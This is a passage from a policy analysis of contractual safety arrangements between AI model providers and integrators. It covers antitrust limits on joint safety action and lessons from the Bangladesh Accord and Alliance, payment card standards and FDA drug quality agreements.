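The risk grows if A has a dominant position or uses safety as a reason to exclude competitors. For example, A might cite safety to forbid B to combine its model with any other company's, even though tests showed no danger. Or A might enforce the pharmacist rule strictly against B while ignoring breaches by a medication product that A owns. A company with little market power could usually do these things lawfully, but a dominant one would need better evidence. A can protect itself by writing down the safety reason for each restriction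 and applying the restriction equally to its own products.

A can normally decide alone to stop supplying an unsafe integrator. It should be more careful about agreeing with C that both will refuse to supply B, because B could lose access to much of the market and claim that its suppliers had organised a boycott. A and C could instead share the facts about B's missing approval screen and decide separately whether to keep supplying it.

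### Should safety cooperation have an exemption?

Anthropic objects to pausing alone because its competitors would carry on. Supporters of an exemption can argue that an agreement between developers would answer this objection. Even if a court would eventually approve such an agreement, a company's lawyers may advise against it because the case could take years and the damages could be enormous.

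Congress accepted a version of this argument in 2015, when it passed a law that protected companies from antitrust claims for exchanging certain information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI incident reports would have fairly clear boundaries, because the reports do not need to include prices or launch dates.

The case against an antitrust exemption is that existing law already allows most useful cooperation. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They did so without an exemption, though fear of antitrust law may have limited what they were willing to share.

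A broad exemption would also let the largest companies choose the safety standards for everyone else. They could require a $10 million test that they could easily afford but a start-up could not. They might sincerely believe the test was necessary and still benefit from the loss of competition. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a joint pause was protecting the public or giving the slowest company time to catch up.

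The argument for an exemption is therefore much stronger for incident reports and test methods than for decisions about which models to release. Lawmakers could limit an exemption to listed subjects, require companies to publish their agreements, and let the exemption expire after a few years unless lawmakers renew it. They could instead let a public authority order a pause. The companies would then be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other, and the order could also bind a developer that had refused to join.

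## Have private safety contracts worked in other industries?

Clothing brands, card networks and drug makers have used contracts to set safety rules for companies they do not own. The clothing brands' first attempt was a memorandum of understanding, and it failed.

### The memorandum that came before the Bangladesh Accord

After a series of factory fires in Bangladesh, unions and campaigners negotiated a memorandum with foreign clothing brands. It provided for independent building inspections and published results. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, 2013), written by two of the groups involved, reports that PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012. The German retailer Tchibo signed a similar text that September. But the programme would start only when four major buyers had signed, and no other company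 did, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 100 workers in November. Gap had helped write the memorandum but chose to run its own programme instead.

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors working to an industry code had visited two of the factories shortly before the collapse. Within weeks of the collapse, about 40 companies signed a binding agreement with largely the same terms as the memorandum. The agreement had 220 signatories by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

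### How the Accord worked

The parties to the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) were brands and unions. The factory owners did not sign it, so each brand had to impose the safety rules through its own dealings with its suppliers. The process had five steps:

1. Engineers working for an independent chief inspector examined a factory. The inspector reported to the factory, the brands and worker representatives within two weeks, and published the report within six.
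2. Every signatory that bought from the factory had to require it to make the repairs by fixed dates.
3. The brands had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for their main suppliers. They could also lend the money or pay for the work directly.
4. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
5. If a brand did not do its part, the unions could complain to a committee of three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could then go to binding arbitration.

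A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' award. The unions had signed the contract, so they did not need to argue that a contract between others protected them, as the workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* had.

By March 2018 the Accord covered 1,621 factories. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that its engineers had found 131,953 hazards in them and confirmed repairs to 97,235, or 74%. In 2013, 97% of the factories had lockable or collapsible gates that could trap workers in a fire, and almost all had since fixed this. The Accord had cut off 96 factories and found 50 whose buildings were so weak that workers had to leave temporarily. The program cost about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 per factory, not counting the repairs.

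The repairs were slow, however. Five years after the collapse, 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms.

The programme continues under a later agreement. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories up to June 2026, of which 81% have been confirmed as repaired. Inspectors found more than a third of these hazards on return visits, so the work may never be complete. The boiler figures illustrate why independent checks matter. Factories reported that 73% of boiler hazards were fixed or ready for inspection, but the Council had confirmed repairs to only 13%. Much of the gap may be a backlog, because routine checks of boiler repairs began only in June 2025.

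### The two arbitration cases

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought claims against two brands under the Bangladesh Accord. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the main issue was whether the brands had required repairs by the deadlines and negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that in September 2017 the tribunal agreed to hear the claims but kept the brands' names confidential. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The first promised substantial funds for repairs. According to IndustriALL, the second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories (about $13,000 per factory) and $300,000 to a worker support fund.

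The brands therefore paid for repairs under the threat of a ruling, but the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract. The cases formally ended two years after the first claim. *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements*, from Global Labor Justice, an advocacy group that supports such agreements, calls the process "overly expensive" and time-consuming. Confidentiality also spared the brands bad publicity, which they may have feared more than the payments.

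### The brands' own Alliance

According to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because unions took part in it and its arbitration was binding. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It had 29 members, including Walmart and Gap, and covered 600 to 700 factories.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety also inspected factories and published the results, but no union could take a member to arbitration. In the Alliance's *Members Agreement*, each member promised not to buy from a factory that "the Member has deemed to be unsafe", so each company decided for itself which factories were unsafe. Donaghey and Reinecke found that the Alliance's legally binding commitments covered only the members' fees.

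In practice, the Alliance was stricter than that wording. A factory that did not comply lost all the Alliance's members as customers, and Boudreau reports that the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. The Accord, which covered more than twice as many factories, had made 133 ineligible by 2019, according to Just Style. The Alliance claimed in its final report that its factories had completed 93% of repairs (Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*).

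The Alliance was also quicker to help workers who lost pay when an unsafe factory closed. It paid them up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days. Under the Accord, workers were entitled to more, but unions had to negotiate with factory owners to get it, and in one case the talks were unfinished after more than a year. Donaghey and Reinecke nevertheless credit the Accord with teaching local unions to negotiate for themselves.

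These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim for binding contracts. *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019), by the labour rights group Worker Rights Consortium, argues that a safety programme in Bangladesh must be a binding agreement with worker representatives to work. The Alliance was not such an agreement, yet its factories made most of their repairs. But the Alliance might have done less without the Accord. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a "levelling up" in which the Alliance adopted some of the Accord's terms to stay credible, including a rule against punishing workers who raised concerns.

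### Did the contracts or the disaster make factories safer?

Public pressure after Rana Plaza clearly explains why so many brands signed, since only two had accepted much the same terms in the 2012 memorandum. But pressure alone may not have produced the repairs.

Factories in the same country but outside both programmes provide a comparison. The government inspected them after the same disaster, but no group of foreign brands was threatening to stop buying from them. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that by 2018 the Accord's factories had dealt with about 84% of their problems and the Alliance's with 90%. Of the 754 factories in the government's programme, only 14% had fixed more than half of theirs. The comparison is imperfect because factories that supply large foreign brands probably have more money and better managers to begin with.

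Conditions improved mainly in building safety, which the contracts covered, and this also suggests that the contracts mattered. Anner found that between 2013 and 2018, the price brands paid for trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% and the real value of Bangladesh's minimum wage fell by about 6%, even though the same brands were under the same public scrutiny. The falling prices may have slowed the repairs by leaving factory owners with less to spend.

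Boudreau's experiment avoids comparing different kinds of factory. In 2017 and 2018 she randomly chose 41 of 84 Alliance factories for early enforcement of a Bangladeshi law on safety committees. The Alliance trained committee members and monitored them closely for six months, and a factory that repeatedly failed to show progress moved closer to suspension. The other 43 had to wait. All 84 faced the same public pressure after Rana Plaza, so that pressure cannot explain the difference between the groups.

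The early group's compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher, and its score on an index of safety and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. These effects are small, and the safety gain was no longer statistically significant a few months later. Badly managed factories did not improve. The Alliance helped pay for the research but could not block it. The experiment tested safety committees rather than major building repairs, so it supports only part of the case for enforcement by buyers.

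Boudreau also cites Amengual and Distelhorst's study of Gap's supplier code, which found that a failing audit grade led factories to improve only if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

The fall in deaths from factory fires and collapses, which Global Labor Justice puts at more than 95%, is weaker evidence than it looks. Disasters as large as Rana Plaza are rare, so a count that starts with that one would have fallen sharply even if nothing had changed.

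### The payment card standard

Shops that accept payment cards have to protect the card data under a standard called PCI DSS. The card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, founded a council to write it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* states that the council does not enforce the standard. The networks do that through a chain of contracts:

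- A card network requires the banks that process card payments to follow its rules.
- Each bank requires the shops it serves to meet the standard, and to repay the bank if the network charges it for a shop's failure.
- The shop needs matching promises from any company that handles card data for it.

The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor whom they pay. Most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Many merchants must also have their systems scanned regularly for weaknesses.

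After hackers stole card numbers from customers of the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, Mastercard charged the company that processed the restaurant's payments about $1.9 million, mostly to cover fraud. The processor passed the bill down the chain of contracts to the restaurant, which paid and then tried to recover the money from its insurer. In 2016 a federal court in Arizona ruled against the restaurant, partly because it had accepted this liability by contract. The contract made Mastercard's charge the restaurant's debt, so the processor did not have to prove a loss, whereas A would.

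Most merchants still struggle to comply with the standard. In Verizon's figures, the share of organisations that fully complied when assessors checked them rose from 48.4% in 2015 to 55.4% in 2016 (Information Security Buzz). It then fell for three years, reaching 27.9% in 2019, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* says the 2019 figure came from 334 assessment reports in 60 countries.

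Those percentages make compliance look worse than it was, because an organisation that misses one control out of hundreds does not count as fully compliant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak* puts the average share of unmet requirements at about 13%. Novak warns that compliant companies do not necessarily have more effective security.

Verizon has reported more than once that none of the companies whose card breaches it investigated was fully compliant at the time. If compliance made no difference, about half of the companies breached in 2016 should have been compliant. But investigators examine a breached company with hindsight and are likely to find at least one missing control. Verizon also has an interest in the result because it sells both security assessments and breach investigations. Its data come from that work, according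 to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low*. Chip cards and better encryption spread during the same period, so even a fall in card theft would not prove that the contracts had worked.

### Quality agreements in drug manufacturing

Drug companies often pay another company to make, test or package their products. *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, recommends that the two companies sign a quality agreement that states who does each task. The agreement should cover routine audits, extra audits when something goes wrong, and how each company tells the other about problems. The FDA advises keeping it separate, or at least severable, from the commercial contract, and may read it during an inspection.

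The agreement also specifies which changes the drug's owner must approve first and which the manufacturer can make without telling the owner. It needs rules for changes to ingredients, equipment and test methods.

A drug's owner and the factory that makes it cannot use their quality agreement to give away their legal duties. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a factory makes an injectable drug on broken equipment with leaking seals. The agreement makes the owner responsible for maintenance, but the owner has done none. The factory is still breaking the law by continuing production, and the owner may be too.

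In another case, the manufacturer finds that its powder is separating and asks to redesign the process. The owner refuses, and the agreement forbids the change without the owner's approval. The manufacturer keeps using the flawed process, which complies with the contract but breaks the law. It would have to stop production to obey both. B would be in a similar position if A refused to let it install a filter that patients needed.

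American law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacturing breaks the quality rules, even if the drug itself is harmless, and forbids companies to ship adulterated drugs. The FDA does not have to show that anyone lost money or broke the quality agreement.

The agreements' own effect is hard to measure because the same legal duties apply without them. The FDA says its cases reflect patterns its investigators often see, including a laboratory that reports passing results for failed tests and an owner that never carries out its scheduled audit. Companies evidently still neglect their duties even when they have both a contract and a regulator. A quality agreement probably helps most when both companies want to comply and need to know who does what.

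### The arrangements compared

| | Who could enforce it | Who inspected | What a breach cost | Did the law stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Unions and brands, through arbitration | Engineers under an independent inspector | A factory lost all its Accord customers; one brand paid $2.3 million to settle | Courts could enforce awards, but the state enforced building law weakly |
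| Alliance | The Alliance, against factories; members owed it little beyond fees | Inspectors the Alliance approved | A factory lost all its Alliance customers | The same weak enforcement, and no arbitration for workers |
| Payment card standard | Card networks and banks | Paid assessors, or the merchant itself | Charges, often after a theft, and possible loss of card payments | Mostly no, though Nevada requires merchants to comply |
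| Drug quality agreements | Each company, and the FDA for the legal duties | The drug's owner and the FDA | Unsaleable drugs and legal action | Yes |

The clearest changes in conduct came in Bangladesh, where a factory could lose many customers at once and someone other than its owner decided whether a repair was finished. Factory owners cared more about keeping their orders than about the contract between the brands and the unions. The contract was more important for the brands, which could otherwise have stopped inspecting factories, or kept buying from unsafe ones, once the public lost interest.

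Card networks can also impose heavy costs, but a merchant that lets its security lapse may pay nothing unless thieves find the weakness. That may be one reason compliance fell so much after 2016.

Financial help probably mattered too. A factory with an 8% profit margin, about the average in Anner's survey, might not have been able to afford a new fire alarm, however much it feared losing orders.

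### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Like a card network, a provider that hosts its model can suspend access to something its customer needs, and it can use a chain of contracts to impose terms on companies it never deals with directly. If A wanted B to pay for breaches without A having to prove its loss, the card industry's charges would be a useful precedent, although A would have to keep its own charges within the penalty rule.

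A and B could also copy the Accord by letting an association of clinics or pharmacists sign their agreement and take disputes to arbitration. The association would care about a missing approval screen even when A preferred to keep B's fees. To avoid a two-year case, the parties could give the arbitrator a short deadline and let the association publish the result.

The drug industry's agreements suit A and B best where a regulator supervises the finished product, as one will for medication software under the EU's AI Act. An ordinary office chatbot usually has no regulator comparable to the FDA.

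The comparison is weaker on collective pressure. An unsafe factory could lose more than 200 customers, while an integrator that loses one provider may switch to another, as FoloToy apparently did. Providers that agreed to cut off an integrator together could face a competition claim. Providers also have less reason than clothing brands to fear the public, because patients rarely know which model is inside a clinic's software, while shoppers know which brand is on a shirt.

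### Where it fails

A fire door usually stays the same after an inspector approves it. Other parts of a factory change, and inspectors in Bangladesh keep finding new hazards as a result, but a model update can change what every clinic's software does on the same day. Yearly inspections like those in the payment card industry would miss most such changes. The drug industry's approach is better because the companies agree in advance which changes need approval. However, B may not know that A has altered the model, whereas a drug manufacturer usually knows when it has replaced a machine.

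Inspection methods are also less settled for AI. The Accord and the Alliance could agree on a common standard based on Bangladesh's building code. Two engineers who calculate the load on a column should get similar answers, but two testers who assess whether a model is safe for clinics may not. A and B can agree on a test for their own product, but a clinic still has no common measure for comparing B's software with a rival's. The card industry's experience suggests that even a detailed common standard would not keep companies compliant between inspections.

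Open-weight models differ most from these examples because an integrator that has downloaded a model may need nothing more from its developer. Clothing brands could withhold orders, and card networks could withhold payments, from companies that needed the relationship to continue.

In Bangladesh, though, the pressure on unsafe factories came from the companies that bought their clothes, not from those that sold them sewing machines. Clinics could put similar pressure on integrators by refusing to buy software built on an open-weight model unless the integrator agrees to independent inspections and to having a pharmacist approve each order. Large hospital chains could probably insist on these terms, but a single clinic would have little bargaining power unless it joined with others.
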